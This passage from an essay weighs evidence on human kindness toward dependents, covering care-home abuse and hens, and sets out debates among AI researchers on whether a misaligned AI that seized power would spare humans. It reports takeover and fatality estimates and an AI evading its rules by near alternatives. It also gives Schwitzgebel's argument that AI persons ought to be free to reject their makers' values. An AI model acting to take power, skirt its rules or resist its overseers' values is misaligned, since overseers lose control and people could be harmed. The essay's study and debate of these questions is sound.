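| Physical | 9% (4 to 18%) | 14% (2 to 58%) |
| Neglect | 12% (3 to 41%) | 12% (0.4 to 82%) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, and those for residents are so wide that the percentages mean little. The 64% figure is a share of staff, not of residents, and comes from only four studies with 1,405 staff. The definition of abuse includes a single act, or failure to act, that causes distress, so it covers a nurse who shouted once in a year as well as one who hit people every week. *Relatives’ experiences with abuse and neglect in Norwegian nursing homes* cites a later survey of 3,693 nursing-home staff in Norway, which produced a similar figure of 60%.

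The figures are also probably too low. Staff may not admit what they have done, and residents may be afraid to complain. Cognitive impairment is one of the main risk factors for abuse, but the studies that sought residents' accounts either questioned only those with normal cognitive functioning or asked relatives.

Most of these workers probably didn't take the job to hurt anyone, and roughly nine in ten reported no physical abuse in a year. Yon and colleagues cite research that found physical abuse is often retaliation against an aggressive resident, and they list the working environment as a risk factor. Pressure may override the workers' concern, as it seems to have done with the hurried seminarians. Staff know their residents far better than the students knew the man in the doorway, so familiarity evidently isn't enough to prevent lapses.

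### AI systems

AI systems may be the next dependents, if they can be harmed. In a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, about one in five American adults thought some AI systems were already sentient, 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI, and 69% supported a ban on developing it. Most of them had not yet had to give up anything to protect an AI system. Such answers can change considerably once people consider what a policy would involve, as they did in the survey on slaughterhouses.

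In *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, Schwitzgebel (2025) argues that if AI systems have the same moral standing as humans, nobody should design them to always put human interests first, even if they would enjoy it. His reason is that a person with self-respect must be able to reject their makers' values and resist mistreatment. He compares a world full of contented AI servants to one with a master race and a race of willing slaves. He accepts that a classical utilitarian, who counts only pleasure and suffering, will probably disagree, and he would allow exceptions in an emergency such as a threat to all humanity. He proposes building obedient systems only when we know that they don't have this standing. Unlike Freeman, who could say that she wanted to be free, or a caged hen, which struggles, a servant designed to want nothing else would never show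 its owners that anything was wrong.

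## Whether humans would reliably be kind to beings they control

How well people treat beings that can't object depends on whether the people in charge care about them. In 2023, a dispute about the dangers of AI came to center on how far people care about such beings. *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), an essay by the AI researcher Nate Soares, argues that wishing strange minds well on their own terms is a human value, which an AI would not acquire merely by being intelligent. For example, people may feel fond of an ant queen and hope she gets what she wants, though she has no such feelings about them.

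Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, accepted that point. He objected to what he saw as the essay's undertone, that an AI which took over would care so little about people that it would kill them all and use their atoms for something else. He still thought a takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions. In the comments, he pointed to humans as the one known example of intelligent beings with power over weaker ones. The people who answered him, though also mainly interested in AI, therefore had to argue about how kind humans are.

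### A millionth of our resources

Christiano used "kindness" to mean caring about whatever weak beings exist and giving some weight to what they want, even if they can offer or threaten nothing. He measured it by the share of resources people would devote to those wants. He thought people care a little about actual cows getting what they want, and kill cows only as a means to something else. He was confident that humanity would devote much more than a millionth of its resources to the wishes of weak beings. He was claiming only that people are kind enough to make a trivial effort for such beings, not a big sacrifice.

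The estimate looks safe. The world economy produces a little over $100 trillion a year, so a millionth of that is a little over $100 million. Efforts to reduce harm on factory farms alone receive more than three times that amount. But a millionth is a very small share, equal to 5 cents a year for someone who earns $50,000.

Someone who cares a little about weak beings may also spend nothing on them. Dana, for example, really cared about hens but spent nothing on their welfare in the shop. Suppose a ruler gives the welfare of weak beings a weight of *w* and her own comfort a weight of 1 − *w*. If every dollar does the same amount of good, whichever side she spends it on, she should spend everything on her own comfort whenever *w* is below one half. If instead each doubling of the money on either side adds the same benefit, she should spend the share *w* on the weak.

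Christiano also considered whether humans are a misleading example. People might focus on kindness because they happen to have it, and then wrongly conclude that it is common among minds. Christiano replied that any species about to build a powerful AI would ask whether the AI would be kind, whatever the species itself was like. That defends the choice of question, but it doesn't remove the bias that comes from humans judging their own kindness.

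Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk who largely agrees with Soares, had listed about ten accidents that helped to make people kind, including the need to trade favours, the use of empathy to predict what others will do, and religion. Christiano answered that many separate factors tend to average out when they add up, so a long list makes it less likely that humans are an outlier. A long list would also mean that human kindness could survive the loss of any one cause. But some of the causes, such as trading favours, are reasons to treat people well if they can return the favour. Christiano replied that people can easily tell the weak from the powerful, and relatives from strangers, and still care a little about all of them.

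### The argument from messy motives

Christiano thought that having messy, varied values makes some kindness more likely, because each separate motive is another chance for kindness to appear. If a person has *n* independent motives and each has a probability *p* of being kind, the chance that at least one is kind is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a person has 1,000 motives, and each independently has a one in 1,000 chance of being kind, the chance that at least one is kind is about 63%. With 5,000 motives, it is over 99%. Most people could therefore have some kindness even if very few motives are kind.

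The result depends heavily on the motives being independent, as Christiano recognised. If some motives share a cause, such as a strict upbringing, so that either all of them are kind or none are, a person with 1,000 motives has far fewer than 1,000 independent chances of having a kind one.

| How the 1,000 motives are related | Independent chances | Chance of at least one kind motive |
|---|---|---|
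| All independent | 1,000 | 63% |
| 100 groups of 10 | 100 | 9.5% |
| 10 groups of 100 | 10 | 1% |
| All share one cause | 1 | 0.1% |

Every row averages one kind motive per person, but in the last row, one person in 1,000 has only kind motives and everyone else has none.

Nobody knows which row describes real people. Their values are certainly not independent, because those next to each other on Schwartz's circle are correlated. For example, someone who cares more than most about friends and family tends to care more than most about strangers too. But how people behave in one situation is a fairly weak guide to how they behave in another, as the tests of children's honesty showed. We can't infer from either finding how many separate motives a person has.

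The same formula applies to cruelty. The computer engineer Wei Dai asked Christiano why a mind with a trace of kindness would not also have a trace of enjoyment in watching its enemies suffer. If each of the 1,000 independent motives also has a one in 1,000 chance of being cruel, about 40% of people will have at least one kind motive and one cruel one, and only about 23% will have a kind motive but no cruel one.

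Christiano replied that he was arguing only against the idea that an AI would be indifferent to people. He added that training gives an AI much less reason to develop spite than evolution gave humans. If he is right about that, Dai's objection is more serious for humans than for AI. Some people do act spitefully in experiments, including Andreoni and Miller's.

### Serving the weak or reshaping them

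Soares doubted that people are kind in Christiano's sense at all. He said he might pay $5 to give all the fish in the world what they want, but not if the same $5 could help the fish grow into beings that understood friendship. He guessed that people who met a young alien species would likewise teach it about friendship instead of granting its wishes. A tiny budget for the weak doesn't guarantee that they get what they want, because the powerful may spend it on something similar that they like better.

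Christiano thought this described some utilitarians better than it described most people. He thought ordinary people would try something else if the creatures they were trying to help hated the help. He also thought that respecting others usually includes letting them run their own lives, and that this is enough to avoid doing something those others would consider as bad as murder.

Soares answered that the aliens might never object. Their preferences might be inconsistent, as human ones are, so they could welcome each small change and still reach an outcome they would have rejected at the start. He compared this to teenagers who have foolish philosophies and suddenly gain the power to commit to them for life. Another commenter replied that anyone worried about harming the aliens in this way could leave them alone.

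Christiano's reply works best for the case he described, where the weaker species can communicate clearly, has preferences about as coherent as ours and is not in anyone's way. Many real dependents don't meet those conditions. Hens can struggle but can't discuss alternatives, and a nursing-home resident with dementia may be unable to explain what is wrong. A being designed to enjoy serving, like the AI systems Schwitzgebel warns against building, would approve of its treatment because its makers had shaped its preferences.

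By the end of the exchange, Soares was somewhat less sure of his conclusion. He said it had moved him towards thinking that an AI with arbitrary goals might keep humans alive and change them to suit itself, rather than kill them. In 2025, he and Yudkowsky discussed the subject again in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that humans care at least slightly about many odd things. For example, one of their parables features aliens with strong views about how many stones belong in a nest, and they expect at least one reader to bring 41 stones indoors to prove a point. But they argue that caring about someone in the right way is a much narrower target than caring about them in some way.

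### Kindness after long reflection

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, where the exchange took place, thought that people might be kind in Christiano's sense now but stop after enough reflection. He expected words such as "agent", "existing" and "preference", which are clear enough in everyday life, to turn out to be badly confused on closer study. He compared them to the idea of gods. Someone in an ancient society might be shocked that later people do nothing for the gods, but the later people don't feel that they have abandoned a value, because they no longer believe the gods exist.

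Habryka thought he might similarly decide that it would be kinder not to favour beings who happen to be alive over others who could exist instead. He also said he doesn't really know what it means for a rat to want something, and that after reflection he might care about some ideal creature that was not much like a rat.

Christiano pointed out that this is a prediction about humans, and he doubted that people who had time to reflect would give up 99% of their kindness to existing beings. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, took Habryka's view to imply that people would eventually let humanity die out and use the resources for something else, even if living people wanted to survive. Greenblatt found that implausible. He could imagine ending spare copies of himself to free up resources, partly because he would accept that decision on his own behalf,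 but he thought most people would keep alive anyone who did not want to die.

Habryka said that this missed his point. He expected that people's ideas of what it means to respect a preference would change in different directions, so that each person would approve of their own conclusion and be appalled by some of the others. One commenter objected that anyone who starts out kind will avoid a process of reflection that leads somewhere horrifying. Habryka replied that it would not feel horrifying to the person reflecting. The same is true of Carlsmith's altruist, who would become an egoist if she read the wrong novel and would then be glad of the change.

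*Niceness is unnatural*, an earlier essay by Soares, describes a simpler way reflection can go wrong. Many people would feel obliged to save a child drowning in front of them but not a distant child. The essay imagines an AI that notices a similar inconsistency in its own niceness and resolves it by ceasing to be nice to anyone. A person could do that too. But the essay also describes someone becoming kinder. This person enjoys sneering at outsiders, but a faint doubt about it eventually leads them to stop, even though the enjoyment was the stronger motive.

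The history of slavery has examples of both outcomes. Coles acted on his belief in equality and freed his slaves, while Alexander Stephens rejected that belief. No experiment on deliberation has lasted long enough to show which outcome is more common. Another commenter suggested that what Habryka worries about may rarely happen, because nice people don't try to be as nice as possible and so don't take niceness to extremes.

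Greenblatt's later views on AI are less reassuring than his reply to Habryka might suggest. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), he predicts that a takeover by misaligned AIs would kill a large fraction of people, though he thinks extinction is unlikely and calls the subject very speculative.

### Who is left out

Other readers thought Christiano had too high an opinion of humans. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?*, a later round-up of the debate, drew several such comments. One reader pointed out that humanity produced both Gandhi and Hitler, and that millions of ordinary people went along with each of them. On this view, people's kindness depends on whom they count as one of their own, and can easily fall to zero for everyone else. The same reader asked how many of your children would have to face starvation before you would kill a dog for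 meat.

Another reader wrote that people may well spend more than a millionth of their resources on animal rights, but that they spend far more on "animal wrongs". Farming supports this, because people use most of the world's farmland for livestock and spend very little on reducing harm on factory farms. The share spent on help isn't enough to tell whether animals are better off under human control, because that also depends on how much harm people do.

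A commenter on Soares's original essay loathes factory farming and would spend a large part of their own money to end it. They like chickens but would not mind a future without any, and they concluded that Christiano's one example was less benevolent than he thought. The comment is weaker evidence than it seems, because Christiano's definition covers only beings that already exist. Someone can refuse to harm any living chicken and still see no reason to breed more. People who protect a species, by contrast, often want it to survive but may do little for any individual animal.

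People may also have learned to be kind mainly to those who could complain. One reader of the round-up argued that caring for others well is a skill that developed over centuries, as the victims of clumsy care complained and forced others to improve. On this view, someone from the Middle Ages who gained enormous power would probably make even the people they loved miserable. If people learned to care this way, they should be worst at caring for those who can't complain. Some evidence from care homes fits this, because cognitive impairment is one of the main risk factors for abuse. But that may also be because impaired residents need more help, which puts more strain on the staff. Handgraaf's bargaining experiment is evidence against the idea, because recipients with no power did better than those with a little.

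### Three claims about human kindness

People in this debate often argued about different claims: that humans have some kindness towards beings in their power, that this kindness outweighs their reasons to harm those beings, and that it holds in every context. Christiano defended only the claim that some kindness exists, while many of his critics were denying that it outweighs other motives.

There is strong evidence that people have some kindness. Most people in dictator games give something, and hardly any of Milgram's participants gave strong shocks when they could choose the voltage. Some of this kindness probably comes from wanting to seem decent, since people give less when they can avoid finding out how their choices affect others. That motive less easily explains why some of Falk and Szech's students refused to let a mouse die even for €47.50.

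Whether kindness outweighs other motives depends on what people stand to gain. If someone gives a weak being's losses a weight of *w* compared with their own gains, they will harm it whenever

gain > *w* × loss

If *w* is one thousandth, people will harm a being for anything worth more than a thousandth of what it loses. Milgram's participants had nothing to gain from a higher voltage, whereas Falk and Szech's students could earn money from a mouse's death, and many of them did. Farmed animals lose nearly everything, while shoppers save a little on each meal. People are more likely to harm a hen than a robin, even if they like both equally, because they want the hen's eggs.

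The claim that kindness holds in every context has the least support. People's kindness varies with their options, how much they know, whether they are in a hurry and what an experimenter asks of them. This inconsistency helps the argument from messy motives, but it weakens the case that people are reliably kind. Suppose 90% of people are kind in each of ten situations. If the same people are kind each time, 90% will be kind all ten times. If the situations are independent, only about 35% will be (0.9¹⁰), although practically everyone will be kind at least once. One person may control an animal or a slave for years, which leaves many chances for a lapse, and some lapses, such as killing, can't be undone.

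In a large society, when one person fails to be kind, another may step in. In the street-camera recordings, somebody usually helped even though most bystanders did not. But those bystanders could walk up to the victim, whereas an owner can keep other people away. The law may also be on the owner's side, as it was when Coles could free his own slaves but not Jefferson's.

### Sudden power and unfamiliar beings

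All this evidence comes from people with ordinary amounts of power, and Wei Dai doubts that human values would work properly in people with much more. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data, and he sees no reason why human values should be different. If people gained new powers faster than their moral thinking could adapt, their values might no longer apply, or might give practically random answers. He thinks people may judge sensibly only in a small range of situations and badly almost everywhere else, which would be a bigger problem than an occasional error in a rare case.

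One of Armstrong's examples is a computer game in which seemingly sentient creatures have evolved by accident. The player has to decide whether it is acceptable to shut the game down. The answer may depend on whether the player saves the game first, whether they ever intend to resume it, and whether identical creatures are living in another copy of the game. Leaving the game running forever might also be wrong, because it could use up resources that would do more good elsewhere. Most people have no settled answers to these questions, so in his terms their values are underdefined.

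One reply from readers was that people can reason explicitly and notice when a situation is strange, and that human reasoning has worked well far outside the conditions in which it evolved. Dai accepted this in part, but thought that reasoning can go wrong for a long time and that some arguments are persuasive but false. Another reply was that gut feelings are the real safeguard. Someone persuaded by a theory that killing a whole class of people will bring about a golden age may still feel that killing so many people is wrong. Dai eventually suggested using reasoning and instinct to check each other. That helps only when they disagree, and people may have no instincts about how to treat creatures in a computer game.

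Experiments give Dai's argument only limited support. Real authority seems to make some people more selfish or more dismissive of those below them, but the studies were small and gave participants very little power. His argument is mostly an extrapolation, but so is the assumption that people would stay as kind as they are now.

### Boundaries instead of shared values

Carlsmith doubts that people's values would converge after reflection. *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), named after an imaginary AI that wants to turn everything into paperclips, suggests niceness as a safeguard that doesn't require convergence. Carlsmith thinks that being nice means treating other beings' preferences as reasons in themselves, so if aliens don't want to die, that is already a reason not to kill them. He also stresses respect for boundaries, such as those around a person's body, home and property.

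Carlsmith imagines a sect of people who mostly want to make paperclips. They obey the law, treat their neighbours well and fill their own garages with boxes of paperclips. Their neighbours may consider this a waste, but a liberal society would not see it as a reason to interfere. Carlsmith thinks that someone who woke up with enormous power on a planet of peaceful alien paperclip-makers should mostly leave them alone too. A strict utilitarian would have a reason to replace both the sect and the aliens with something happier. Respect for boundaries therefore addresses Soares's worry about reshaping the weak, without requiring the powerful to work out exactly what the weak want.

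List's dictator games give this idea some support. When both players had worked for their money, most dictators neither gave nor took any, so respect for property protected strangers more than generosity did. But more than a quarter of dictators still took something.

The main difficulty for beings under someone's control is that boundaries can protect the owner. The law treated Jefferson's slaves as part of his property, just as it treats hens as part of a farmer's. Carlsmith accepts that people must not torture anyone in their own back garden, including any digital minds that can suffer, and says that drawing the lines takes much more work. A commenter on his essay noted that boundaries alone don't distinguish abusing a child from making the child go to school or get vaccinated. People also have to decide what counts as harm. Leaving a dependent alone can be cruel too, since a nursing-home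 resident may need someone to feed and wash them.

Boundaries may also become harder to enforce. Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher, suggested in the same comments that boundaries work today partly because defence is reasonably easy, and that new weapons could change this. If people could one day create sentient minds on a home computer, other people might not know what happened to those minds.

Carlsmith also argues that AI systems with moral standing should get some influence over the society they share with humans. Dai preferred that humans keep control while they work out what is right, because they could share power later but might be unable to take it back. Carlsmith replied that a small group of programmers could use the same argument to keep power from the rest of humanity. Dai thought the cases differed because taking power from other people would start conflicts, and because small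 groups that try to solve morality alone have a poor record. But he also observed that many seemingly idealistic people in history refused to give up power once they had it, which is a reason to doubt any plan to be kind later, including his own.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith argues that an AI can be safe if it reliably refuses to do certain things, such as seizing power, even if its long-term goals differ from ours. Refusing an act requires less agreement than wanting the same future, so small errors in the AI's values should matter less. People may also find it easier to keep a rule against beating prisoners than to care deeply about every prisoner. Carlsmith acknowledges that an AI with goals of its own may look for the closest permitted alternative to what its rules forbid. People do this too. Under a rule against very small cages, for example,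 farmers can still keep hens in slightly larger ones.
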